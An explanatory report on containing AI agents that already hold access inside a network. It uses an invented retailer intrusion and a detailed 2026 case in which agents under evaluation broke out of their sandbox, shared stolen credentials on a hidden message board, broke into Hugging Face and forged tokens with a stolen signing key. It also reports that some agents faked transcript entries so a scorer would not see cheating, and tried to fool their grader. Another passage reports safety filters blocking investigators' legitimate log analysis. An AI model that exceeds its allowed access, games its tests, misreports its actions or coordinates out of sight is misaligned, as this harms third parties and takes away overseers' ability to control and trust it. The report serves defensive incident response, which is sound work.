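# Interrupting an AI agent partway through a chain of privilege escalation

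## What does it take to stop an agent that already has access?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on computers, such as by running commands, reading files and logging in to other services. Criminals use agents to break into networks, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Most computer security work aims to keep intruders out, but once an agent is inside with stolen passwords or keys and access to several machines, the defender has to find everything the agent can use and take it away while the agent is still running.

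### How an agent run works

The model itself only produces text. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards, signals-intelligence and cyber-defence agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), therefore defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. An agent run is one instance of a model working on a task through this software in a loop.

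1. The program sends the model the task and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model returns text that proposes an action, for instance a command to list the files in a directory.
3. The program executes the command on some machine and collects the output, including any error message.
4. The program adds the output to the record and sends the whole record back to the model.

The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished, when the run reaches a time or cost limit, or when somebody stops the program. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a research environment in which each run had its own container, a sealed-off compartment on a shared machine, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer.

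An agent's commands can take effect on one machine while its program runs on another, and the model often runs on a third, in a data centre. In that case, wiping the first machine does not stop the loop. A refused login comes back as an error message, which the model can take into account in its next proposal. In a timeline of the intrusion, quoted by Willison (2026), Hugging Face's engineers list "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced" among the things that agents change. So a defender who removes access piece by piece also shows the agent what no longer works.

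### An invented intrusion

Suppose a retailer processes its suppliers' invoices on a cluster, a group of machines that software manages as one. An agent running on somebody else's computers has found a flaw in the invoice upload page that lets it run code in the container that reads the invoices. The container is its first foothold, meaning a machine, account or service on which the agent can already act.

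The container holds a token that the invoice program uses to identify itself to the rest of the cluster. The token is a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password or key. The retailer has given this token more permissions than the invoice program needs. The agent reads the token and uses those permissions to take control of the host, the machine that runs this container and a dozen others. This step is privilege escalation, which means gaining more permissions than one had at the start.

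On the host, the agent finds a second credential, an access key that the retailer's deployment system uses to install software in a separate cluster that holds the customer database. It uses the key to log in there. Security staff call this lateral movement, which means using access to one system to enter another. The login may look normal because the key is genuine. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let its holder into a system without determining which actions the holder is authorised to take. Finally, the agent creates an administrator account for itself in the customer cluster and gives it an inconspicuous name. The account gives the agent persistence, which means a way to regain access after a restart or a partial clean-up.

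This order of events is not unusual. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar one, from a single processing worker to the machine running it, then to cloud and cluster credentials, then into several internal clusters over a weekend.

Somebody at the retailer now notices. At that moment the agent holds the following:

| What the agent holds | Kind | What it allows |
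|---|---|---|
| Invoice container | Foothold | Running commands in the invoice cluster |
| Host | Foothold | Reading everything in all the containers on that machine |
| Session in the customer cluster | Foothold | Reading and copying customer data |
| Invoice token | Credential | Acting as the invoice program |
| Deployment key | Credential | Entering the customer cluster from any machine that can reach it |
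| Administrator account | Persistence | Returning to the customer cluster without the key |

Containment means stopping the agent from gaining or using further access, even if every row of the table stays in place for the moment. It can be quick and crude. Eradication means removing all the rows, which requires a complete list of them. The retailer has to draw up that list from whatever traces the agent left, so a credential that nobody saw the agent read will not be on it.

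### The four cuts

A defender can cut off the agent itself, its credentials, its network paths or its footholds.

To cut off the agent itself, somebody stops the program that runs the loop or refuses its requests to the model. No new commands reach the retailer after that. Everything in the table is still there, though. The key still opens the customer cluster and the administrator account still works. If the agent had started a long copy of the customer database, the copying carries on, because the retailer's own machine is doing the work and needs no further instructions. Whoever finds the key later can also use it, and that may be another agent. On 19 July 2026, by OpenAI's account, agents in a separate evaluation run came across signing-key material that earlier activity had left in a shared software store, and used it to make a new administrator token. (A signing key is the secret with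 which a service issues tokens, so its holder can make valid ones at will.)

Revoking the invoice token and the deployment key prevents further use of those two credentials, but the agent keeps its other access. It still controls the host, because that control no longer depends on the token, and it still has the administrator account, which has its own password. It may also keep its open session in the customer cluster, because some systems check a credential only at login. A hurried defender can easily make the mistake of replacing credentials on a machine that the agent still controls. The invoice program needs a token to work, so the retailer issues a new one to the container, and the agent reads it there because it controls the host.

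To cut the agent's network access, the retailer can block egress, the outbound traffic from a cluster, especially to the internet, or tighten segmentation, which divides a network so that each part reaches only the parts it needs. Blocking all traffic out of the invoice cluster stops the output of the agent's commands from getting back to the model, so the loop has nothing new to work on there. Code that is already running inside the cluster keeps running. The deployment key is by now in the agent's own record, outside the retailer's network, and it works from any machine that can reach the customer cluster, so isolating the invoice cluster doesn't protect the customer cluster. Genuine suppliers may get no replies to their invoices during the block, and the footholds will still be there when the retailer lifts it.

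Removing the footholds takes away the places the agent acts from. The retailer deletes the container, rebuilds the host from a clean copy, ends the session in the customer cluster and deletes the administrator account. This leaves the flaw in the upload page and the credentials that the agent copied. An agent that is still running can use either to get back in, and it has a complete record of how it got in the first time. Hugging Face listed closing the entry route first among its repairs, ahead of rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

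No single measure is enough for the retailer, and measures taken hours apart may undo one another. A reasonable order would be to block traffic into and out of both clusters, revoke the credentials and rebuild the machines while the block is in place, and then issue new credentials only to rebuilt machines. This takes both clusters out of service, including the one that holds the customer database. If the retailer cannot tolerate that outage, it will have to cut off less access and accept that the agent may keep some.

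### Operator and target

The retailer is the target, the organisation whose systems the agent has entered. The operator is the organisation or person running the agent. Normally, only the operator can stop the loop directly, because it controls the program. The operator should also have a record of every command, which shows what the agent took. The target has to infer what the agent did from logins, processes and odd traffic. It can still revoke the credentials it issued, close its own network and rebuild its own machines without knowing who the operator is.

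An operator can stop its own agent but can't cancel another organization's passwords. When OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July 2026, they had to contact Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Even if the target rebuilds every machine, it can't stop the agent from trying again.

The two may also take a while to find each other, because the commands can come from a bystander's address. At Hugging Face, the agent worked from a sandbox on another company's infrastructure, described in the timeline that Willison quotes as "an external launchpad". A cloud provider can shut down such a launchpad, and if the operator rents its model over the internet, the vendor can refuse the requests. Both measures are partial, since the agent may find another launchpad and the operator may find another vendor.

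Sometimes the operator and the target are the same organisation, for example when a company's AI office assistant gets into its payroll system. That organisation can then make all four cuts, although different departments probably control them. In rarer cases, an outside operator has installed the agent's program on one of the target's machines, and the target can stop the loop by switching that machine off.

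Official guidance differs in the same way. NIST, NSA and CISA write mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and ask them to build mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is for potential targets, and none of its recommendations acts on the agent itself. It recommends exposing fewer machines to the internet, narrowing permissions, segmenting networks, keeping logs that an intruder cannot alter, and naming people who may carry out containment steps that the organisation has already approved and tested.

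### Why the agent is there

Whether the operator will help depends on how the agent came to be in the target's systems.

The agent may belong to a criminal. By November 2026 CISA had responded to numerous incidents in US federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure in which attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, ready-made software that directs AI agents to carry out stages of a break-in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency believes attackers' costs have fallen, largely because such frameworks are widely available and work with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Anyone can download an open model, and a criminal who runs one on private hardware will not stop it on request,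 nor can a vendor cut off access. A reseller depends on a vendor, which could close the reseller's account if it could identify it. Otherwise the target has to stop the agent itself by revoking credentials, restricting network access and removing the agent's footholds.

An agent with an honest operator can also end up following an attacker's instructions. In what security researchers call prompt injection, the attacker plants them in an email or web page that a company's assistant reads. The model receives them as text in the same record as its genuine task, and may act on them. The operator will stop the run once it notices, but the attack is hard to notice because the agent is using credentials the operator gave it and much of its traffic resembles its ordinary work. Stopping the run also leaves the email in the inbox, where the next run may read it and be hijacked too, so eradication has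 to include removing the planted text.

Or there may be no attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. "Uninstructed" means directed by neither the operator nor an adversary. The agencies count prompt injection as instruction, so the term excludes hijackings. It does cover the July 2026 break-in, in which the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity exercises and went looking for the solutions. In such a case the operator has good reason to stop the run but may not know that anything is wrong. The operator also has to consider other runs, because copies of the same model working on the same exercises may find the same way out.

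The agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a system or body of information. A single break-in can therefore be a control incident for the AI system's operator and a cybersecurity incident for the organization attacked, and the two may investigate for days without hearing of each other.

From inside its own network, a target may not be able to tell whether an agent was sent by an attacker, hijacked or straying. By 16 July 2026, when it published its account, Hugging Face had closed the entry route, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing which model had powered the attack. CISA's assessment is that attackers' agents increase the speed and scale of intrusions but use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses. If that also holds for hijacked and straying agents,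 a target can begin by cutting off the same access whatever the cause. The cause matters more afterwards, when the target needs to know whether there is an operator it can call and whether the agent is likely to return.

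## What happened when OpenAI and Hugging Face had to stop the same agents?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to write a working attack for it. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to find out the most the models could do. In late June agents in these runs took over a server inside OpenAI. The company rebuilt the server, but agents were back on the internet within two days. They then broke into Hugging Face, which locked them out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in a week later, while stopping a further intrusion into its own cloud systems.

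Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from the two companies. OpenAI's technical report covers April to the end of July and times the agents' actions to the minute. It has far less detail on what OpenAI's staff were doing and why, and the company is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Hugging Face gave its account in a disclosure on 16 July and in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July that covers only 9 to 13 July. According to the extracts in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the engineers reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs that the agents had left on their launchpad, and matched them with the company's own logs.

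The independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they had transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs and a copy of the messages that agents had sent one another. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded everything after 13 July, as well as the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The evidence about what OpenAI's responders did therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

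### The package server, 26 June to 8 July

The agents worked in containers with no direct connection to the internet. They installed software through a package server inside OpenAI, which ran Artifactory, and many of the runs shared one credential for it. In May some agents began leaving each other notes on this server, and on 26 May agents also got it to fetch material from the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both activities around that time, but OpenAI does not report that anyone acted on them.

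On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run got an administrator token by exploiting a flaw in how the server renewed tokens. Within half an hour they had made two administrator accounts. Over the following week they installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the server, and they used the server to pass credentials and results to one another.

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents on the second day. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which one machine tries many network entrances in turn. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI does not explain why, but the alert may have seemed tolerable because ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack something.

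The agents kept their administrator rights for another eight days, until their traffic led to their discovery. They overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July (all times are UTC). While restoring it the next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created, along with unauthorised repositories and the plug-ins. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 on 6 July, a rebuilt server was running. OpenAI had blocked the vulnerable route on it, limited the kinds of request that agents could make, and removed the shared credential from new runs. Drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents' messages were also gone.

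OpenAI's response was fairly thorough. It had revoked credentials, narrowed the network routes and rebuilt the server that the agents had used as a foothold, and it told Wijk and colleagues that it had also paused a number of evaluations. The repair held at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed around midday on 6 July. OpenAI let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July, and the earliest of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues could examine started at about 21:00 that evening. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public website. The rebuilt server had been up for just under 47 hours by then, but the new runs had been going for only about three.

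OpenAI had repaired a server, but much of what caused the break-in remained, including the unchanged ExploitGym tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with a large budget and a task it cannot solve will keep trying other things.

The models had not changed either. Most of the damage was done by an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when agents could post messages and reach the internet through the package server. OpenAI's later review found that, over one of the training runs behind this model, it had probed the surrounding infrastructure more and more often and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Wiping the server removed the notes but did not undo this training.

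Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that it existed or how much the communication between agents mattered, so they approved a restart without addressing it. On 8 July, agents found that they could create folders on the rebuilt server and began writing messages in the folder names.

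### Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July

More than 50 agents were using the new board within a few hours of its first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used it, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

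The agents were separate runs in separate containers, but they were hard to stop because they pooled their results. Once an agent had posted a credential or a working technique to the board, the others could use it whether or not that agent was still running.

On 9 July agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for further attacks. OpenAI says the first command ran there at 08:30, but Hugging Face says commands were running with full control of the container from 04:01, according to noze's detailed summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The next morning an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

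Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made the Hugging Face machine processing it leak some of its secrets. At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on one of these machines, which Hugging Face calls workers. By the evening, the agents controlled the worker's host. According to noze's summary, a stolen credential gave access to several clusters at once at 22:43, because somebody had mistakenly added a shared account to the most powerful administrator group. By OpenAI's count, the agents went from first running code on a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 workers in total.

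The agents also obtained a Hugging Face signing key and a key to the company's private network. On Saturday evening they confirmed that their token for its staff messaging platform worked. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a study of what the agents left on public websites, describes them searching the company's Slack for information about their test. An intruder who can search staff messages may also be able to read the responders' plans, although none of the accounts reports that these agents did.

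Hugging Face's monitoring had detected parts of this. In its disclosure, the company says it did so by using a language model to sort security signals and by correlating several of those signals. According to noze's account of the later timeline, several layers of monitoring had produced warnings, but their priority stayed too low and they were never combined while the attack was running. The two accounts could both be true if the correlation came late.

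In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but gave no exact time. The agents' last recorded action was on Monday the 13th at 14:14, after the security team had cut their network access. Staff probably recognised the intrusion on the Monday, or possibly late on the Sunday. By then, agents had been running commands on production machines for more than a day. Hugging Face's list of repairs included a change that pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had been part of the problem.

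Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July by shutting off network access, revoking credentials and asking Modal to lock them out of the launchpad. It rebuilt the machines they had controlled and closed the flaws in dataset processing that had let them in. It also began replacing secrets, despite having no evidence that anyone had stolen them, tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, and stopped workers from reading cloud credentials off the machines they run on. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

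Wijk and colleagues could see some of the agents' reactions. One agent got a service-unavailable error, took it for an overload and decided to wait. Another considered creating a new token for a service it had been using, then also waited. A third posted on the message board that its Hugging Face token was now invalid. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a much more persistent agent, which "rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path". Hugging Face's engineers do describe agents that switched channels when something blocked them, but those blocks could include automatic filters that the agents met one at a time. On the 13th, the agents lost many kinds of access at once, and neither company reports that they got back in.

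Hugging Face's account of the damage concentrates on customers. It says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, a similar test, and the only customer records they read were data about search queries. It found no tampering with public models or published software. OpenAI's list includes what the agents took from Hugging Face itself, such as four private code repositories, database credentials and dozens of keys to other firms' services. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but someone who read only Hugging Face's would underestimate how much the company had to replace.

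Customers suffered little harm, probably more because the agents were looking for information about their test than because of containment. Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers who wrote the timeline, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent with the same access and instructions to destroy data would have had all of Sunday to do it.

### The runs that ended on 12 July

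At about 01:30 on 12 July, a day and a half before Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to identify the eleven most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven runs had ended by early on the morning of 12 July.

Nobody has publicly explained this. The runs belonged to two batches with different starting times, and the investigators saw no agents mention that many of them would run out of budget at the same time. They think an outside process killed the runs, but they did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm it. OpenAI's report does not mention the event. The company did not connect its agents with Hugging Face until 20 July, so it is very unlikely to have ended the runs to protect Hugging Face.

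If the attack had collapsed at that point, the defenders at Hugging Face would deserve little credit for stopping it. OpenAI's own list of events shows that it didn't. After 01:30 on the 12th, agents did the following:

- At 06:29 they began mapping Hugging Face's production databases.
- At 09:50 they confirmed that a forged token worked on its internal storage service.
- By 16:18 they had collected credentials from workers in four cloud regions, including those for the production databases.
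- At 22:59 they joined their launchpad to the company's private network.
- At 00:50 on the 13th they downloaded its source code.

Hugging Face also logged about 3,900 actions on the 12th, slightly more than on the first day of the campaign. Some of the most serious thefts therefore came after the main coordinators' runs had ended.

The agents' access outlasted their runs. Stolen credentials were still on the message board and still worked. On the compromised workers, one agent had installed a small program that fetched new commands every five seconds from a file in a public dataset, so another agent with access to that file could carry on from there. Wijk and colleagues also name a different agent as an important new coordinator on 13 July, mainly for an attack on OpenAI's package server and, with less confidence, for what remained of the Hugging Face attack.

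The ended runs did make the attack smaller. Message traffic about Hugging Face fell sharply on the 12th, which the investigators attribute partly to there being fewer runs and partly to disappointment, because the agents had looked for ways to fool the program that scored their test and found nothing useful. Without any action by Hugging Face, the remaining runs would presumably have reached their limits and the attack would have faded out. But the stolen credentials would still have worked, and later runs could have found them, so I think it took Hugging Face's measures to remove the access. The lockout held on Monday, but this is only weak evidence that it would have held on Saturday evening, when hundreds of agents were working on the problem at once.

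### Finding out what to revoke

Hugging Face could cut network access without knowing exactly what the agents had taken, but it needed a full list of the stolen credentials to revoke them all. The agents had made that list hard to compile by splitting much of their data into pieces, compressing and encrypting it, and scattering it over public websites and datasets. The log the engineers wanted to analyse held more than 17,000 events.

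Hugging Face's engineers first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's disclosure did not name the models, but according to noze, the later timeline identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. They did in hours what they estimate would usually take days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

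The disclosure doesn't include how much time was lost to the refusals, but the stakes are clearer. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and that the engineers found the rest after working out the agents' encryption. If they had stopped at the simple search, the other three quarters would not have been replaced, except for any that the precautionary replacement happened to include.

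Wijk and colleagues ran into the same obstacle at OpenAI. They were using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and its cybersecurity filters interfered until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. They call this access crucial to their work. They had OpenAI's cooperation from the start, but a company in the middle of an intrusion may have to ask its vendor for help over a weekend.

Their work also shows that an operator's records need checking. Some agents had learned to run one command while the transcript showed another, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained such faked entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors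 see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. The difference matters to a responder who is using the transcripts to work out which credentials an agent has read.

### The signing key

While Hugging Face was dealing with its intrusion, agents were also breaking into OpenAI's rebuilt package server. At 08:46 on 13 July, a few hours before the last recorded action at Hugging Face, they used another previously unknown flaw to run code on the server and steal its signing key. They used the key to make themselves an administrator token. Half an hour later they were listing the server's users, groups and permissions, and OpenAI did not notice the break-in for six days.

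Anyone who holds a signing key can make new tokens, so revoking the old ones does not keep them out as long as the server trusts that key. The agents of 13 July left the encrypted key, the material for decrypting it, and code for making tokens in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

The agents that made a new administrator token from these on 19 July belonged to a separate run and used a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's later model Astra. The run that stole the key did not need to keep anything running on the server for this to happen, and responders looking for a hidden program or a suspicious account would not have found the source of the access. OpenAI's clean-up in early July could not have prevented it, because the key was stolen a week later.

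OpenAI had meanwhile read about the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool raised the alert that finally led OpenAI to its own agents. It had detected unusual calls to the cloud provider from the package server's identities. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI describes this as "shortly after investigating the initial alert", but its list of events shows how much the agents gained in the meantime.

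| Time (UTC) | Since the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | – | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents steal tokens from a system that builds software, and use cloud credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents break out of a container and take control of its host |
| 16:35 | 4 h 32 min | Agents create a highly privileged group of containers in the cluster; a second group soon gains access to a copy of a machine's disk |
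| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server |
| 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | Agents control test machines to which other agents are connecting |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | Agents solve a test challenge with a working attack |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the runs |

The 956 secrets came from the service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys for this environment. They included master keys for the package server and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with monitoring. During the same run, agents became administrators of the whole cluster and set up public entry points that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

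OpenAI does not explain what its responders did during those five and a half hours. They probably spent part of the time finding out which of the company's many workloads was making the calls, because the link to ExploitGym emerged only after the alert. The early hour probably slowed them too, since 12:03 UTC is five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also come at weekends.

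Most of the access in the table dates from after the alert, including every secret that the agents read from the central store. Stopping the runs at 14:00 would have spared OpenAI much of the work that followed.

### Clean-up and shutdown

Stopping the runs did not remove what the agents had set up. The administrator account from 16:48 remained until responders deleted it at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. Early that day they also shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They used clean images to restore the machines known to be compromised, and started rebuilding the entire cluster, including its database and storage.

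This time OpenAI blocked the research containers' access to the package server and then removed the server from that environment, rather than putting a repaired version back into service for the agents. It also denied all outbound traffic from the containers for a while and made ExploitGym impossible to launch. In early July the company had closed the particular routes that the agents had used, but now it was closing routes they might use next and accepted that this would delay research.

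OpenAI's responders called Hugging Face the same day about the credentials, which they had found in an account at another company where agents were storing stolen data. Hugging Face had also found that account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion without help from the agents' operator, but in the week since the lockout, the operator had gone on running the same kind of test with a stolen signing key in its own server.

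OpenAI then turned to the models, and by 23 July staff had reported all workloads on the research model's family as shut down and had locked away the weights, the files that make up a trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, six days after the family was supposed to be off, it found another checkpoint, a saved version from the same family, still receiving a little traffic and shut it down. OpenAI does not report that this checkpoint did any harm.

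The agents left some of their code outside both companies' systems. They stored it on a public link-shortening service, spread over almost a million links, each leading to the next. In September, Swarm traces followed the chains and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Some contained Hugging Face keys, which no longer worked because the company had revoked them in July. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners, and told the researchers that it had already seen the same code elsewhere, but it had not known about this set of links. The code also contained details of Hugging Face's internal systems, which the company asked the researchers to redact, though the links had by then been public for more than two months.

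## How much time do defenders have?

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. The agents read secrets from Hugging Face's production machines for more than two days before the company locked them out. Whether such delays are too long depends on how much time the intruder needs.

### Schwartau's condition

The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed this as an inequality in his book *Time Based Security* (1999):

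P > D + R

P is the time an attacker needs to get past the protection and do the harm. D, the detection latency, is the time from the attacker's action until a defender recognizes the intrusion. R, the response time, is the time from that recognition until the interruption takes effect. Protection holds if P is greater than D + R.

Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop. The alarm goes off one second after robbers smash the window, and the police need about two minutes to handle the call and get a car there, so D + R is 121 seconds. If the window offers no resistance, P is zero and the robbers have 121 seconds inside before the police arrive. If it could withstand three minutes of hammering, the police would arrive before the robbers got in.

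P is much harder to know for a network than for a shop window, which can be tested by having somebody hit it, because a network's P depends on flaws the defender hasn't found yet and on which harm the defender wants to prevent. At Hugging Face, the first loss came at 04:38 on 11 July, when a worker returned some of its secrets to an agent. The times that OpenAI and noze give for later steps span two days.

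| What the agents had done | Time since the first leak |
|---|---|
| Shared working Hugging Face credentials on their message board | 26 min |
| Run a first command on a worker | 11 h 29 min |
| Taken control of a host | 15 h 15 min |
| Become administrators of several clusters | 18 h 5 min |
| Downloaded private source code | 44 h 12 min |
| Taken their last recorded action | 57 h 36 min |

Each row above the last is a separate deadline. If Hugging Face had needed eleven hours to notice the leak and close the route, it would have lost some credentials, but no agent would have run a command on its machines. In fact it needed about 57 hours and missed every deadline in the table. (OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours for the escalation starts at the first command.)

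Detection latency (D) continues after a sensor records something. At Hugging Face, it kept growing while warnings had too low a priority, so the company's new rule about paging a responder within minutes could help more than another sensor would.

The shorter of the two delays can be the more harmful one. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came just over six days after agents stole its signing key. The five and a half hours that followed the alert were less than 4% of the whole period, but the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets during that time.

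### Counting actions

A defender can also estimate how much an intruder gets done during the delay. If the intruder acts at a rate r, the number of actions before the cut is roughly

n = r(D + R)

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack provides a rate of actions. noze lists the number of recovered actions for each day, and the five numbers add up to 17,613, the total in Hugging Face's online replay. The record covers only part of the first and last days, so the hourly rates below for those days use only the hours covered.

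| Day | Actions | Per hour | In 30 minutes | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 175 | 88 | Leaving OpenAI's environment, setting up channels for commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | 24 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | 160 | Breaking into Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | 81 | Using stolen credentials, reaching the internal network |
| 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 | 40 | Copying data, cleaning up |

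On 11 July, a 30-minute delay would have allowed the agents about 160 actions, and a 3-minute delay about 16. The actual delay, counted from the first leak, allowed them around 11,000, assuming the actions of 11 July were spread evenly over the day.

These figures come from only some of the agents' logs on the launchpad, which were all Hugging Face could recover, according to the engineers' summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of what the agents did elsewhere, such as in their own containers at OpenAI, is missing. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so 7,677 actions on the busiest day would be eleven per agent, which an agent can get through in a few minutes. The true rate was probably much higher than 320 an hour, although many of the missing actions never touched Hugging Face.

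### Why the count is a poor measure of harm

Fortune quotes Hugging Face as saying that most of the actions failed and "went nowhere". Agents also repeated themselves and returned to tasks they had already finished, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*. Even some of the successful actions had no effect. Carreira, the Hugging Face engineer, noticed that whenever an agent sent the cloud provider a destructive command, it added a setting that made the provider simulate the command instead of running it.

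A few of the other actions had large consequences, although the total counts each of them as one action, the same as a mistyped command. According to breached.company (2026), the agents obtained 136 keys by reading a single record in a cluster's store of secrets. These included the key to the private network and the credential that later made them administrators of several clusters, and everything the agents did afterwards followed from that read.

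One could try to repair the estimate by including the chance that an action matters. Suppose each action has a one in a thousand chance of opening up something new. A 30-minute delay at the 11 July rate would then give the agents a 15% chance of at least one such step, and a 3-minute delay would give them a 1.6% chance. On these assumptions, a faster response looks very worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent every action.

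The weak point is the assumption that each action is equally likely to succeed. An agent that has just read 136 keys has 136 promising options and can try them at once. breached.company reports that the agents became administrators on two clusters within one second, because the same credential worked on both. That day's average was one action every eleven seconds. Successes therefore come in bursts, and a three-minute delay right after an agent steals credentials can do more harm than a three-hour delay during the reconnaissance of 10 July.

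All those failures can also raise or lower D. A failed login or a blocked request leaves a trace, so an intruder that fails thousands of times gives the defender thousands of chances to notice. But the defender also has to pick out the few attempts that worked, and breached.company thinks the surrounding failures hid the successful chain. Hugging Face's experience fits both views, since it had the warnings and still did not see the attack in time. A simple alarm on the number of failures would probably have drawn attention sooner than a search for the one attempt that got through.

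### How fast other intrusions were

The July agents were working on test problems and had no particular reason to hurry. Criminals may have more reason to. Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, has described several intrusions in 2026 that it attributes to AI agents.

In one of them, the attackers collected cloud credentials from a machine they had entered and used them to look around the victim's cloud account. They found a key to another server there, and from that server they reached a database and copied its contents. Security Magazine reports that the entire chain took less than an hour. D and R together would have to be well under an hour to keep the database private. This is only one intrusion, so it shows what is possible more than what is usual.

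*Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes another single case, which Sysdig observed on 29 May. An agent entered a container through a vulnerable programming notebook, an interactive page for running code. It then took control of the host, read password data and login keys there, and used the container's own token to copy all the secrets in the cluster. Clark doesn't report how long the agent took to get from entry to the secrets, but gives unusually detailed reasons for thinking that an AI was in control.

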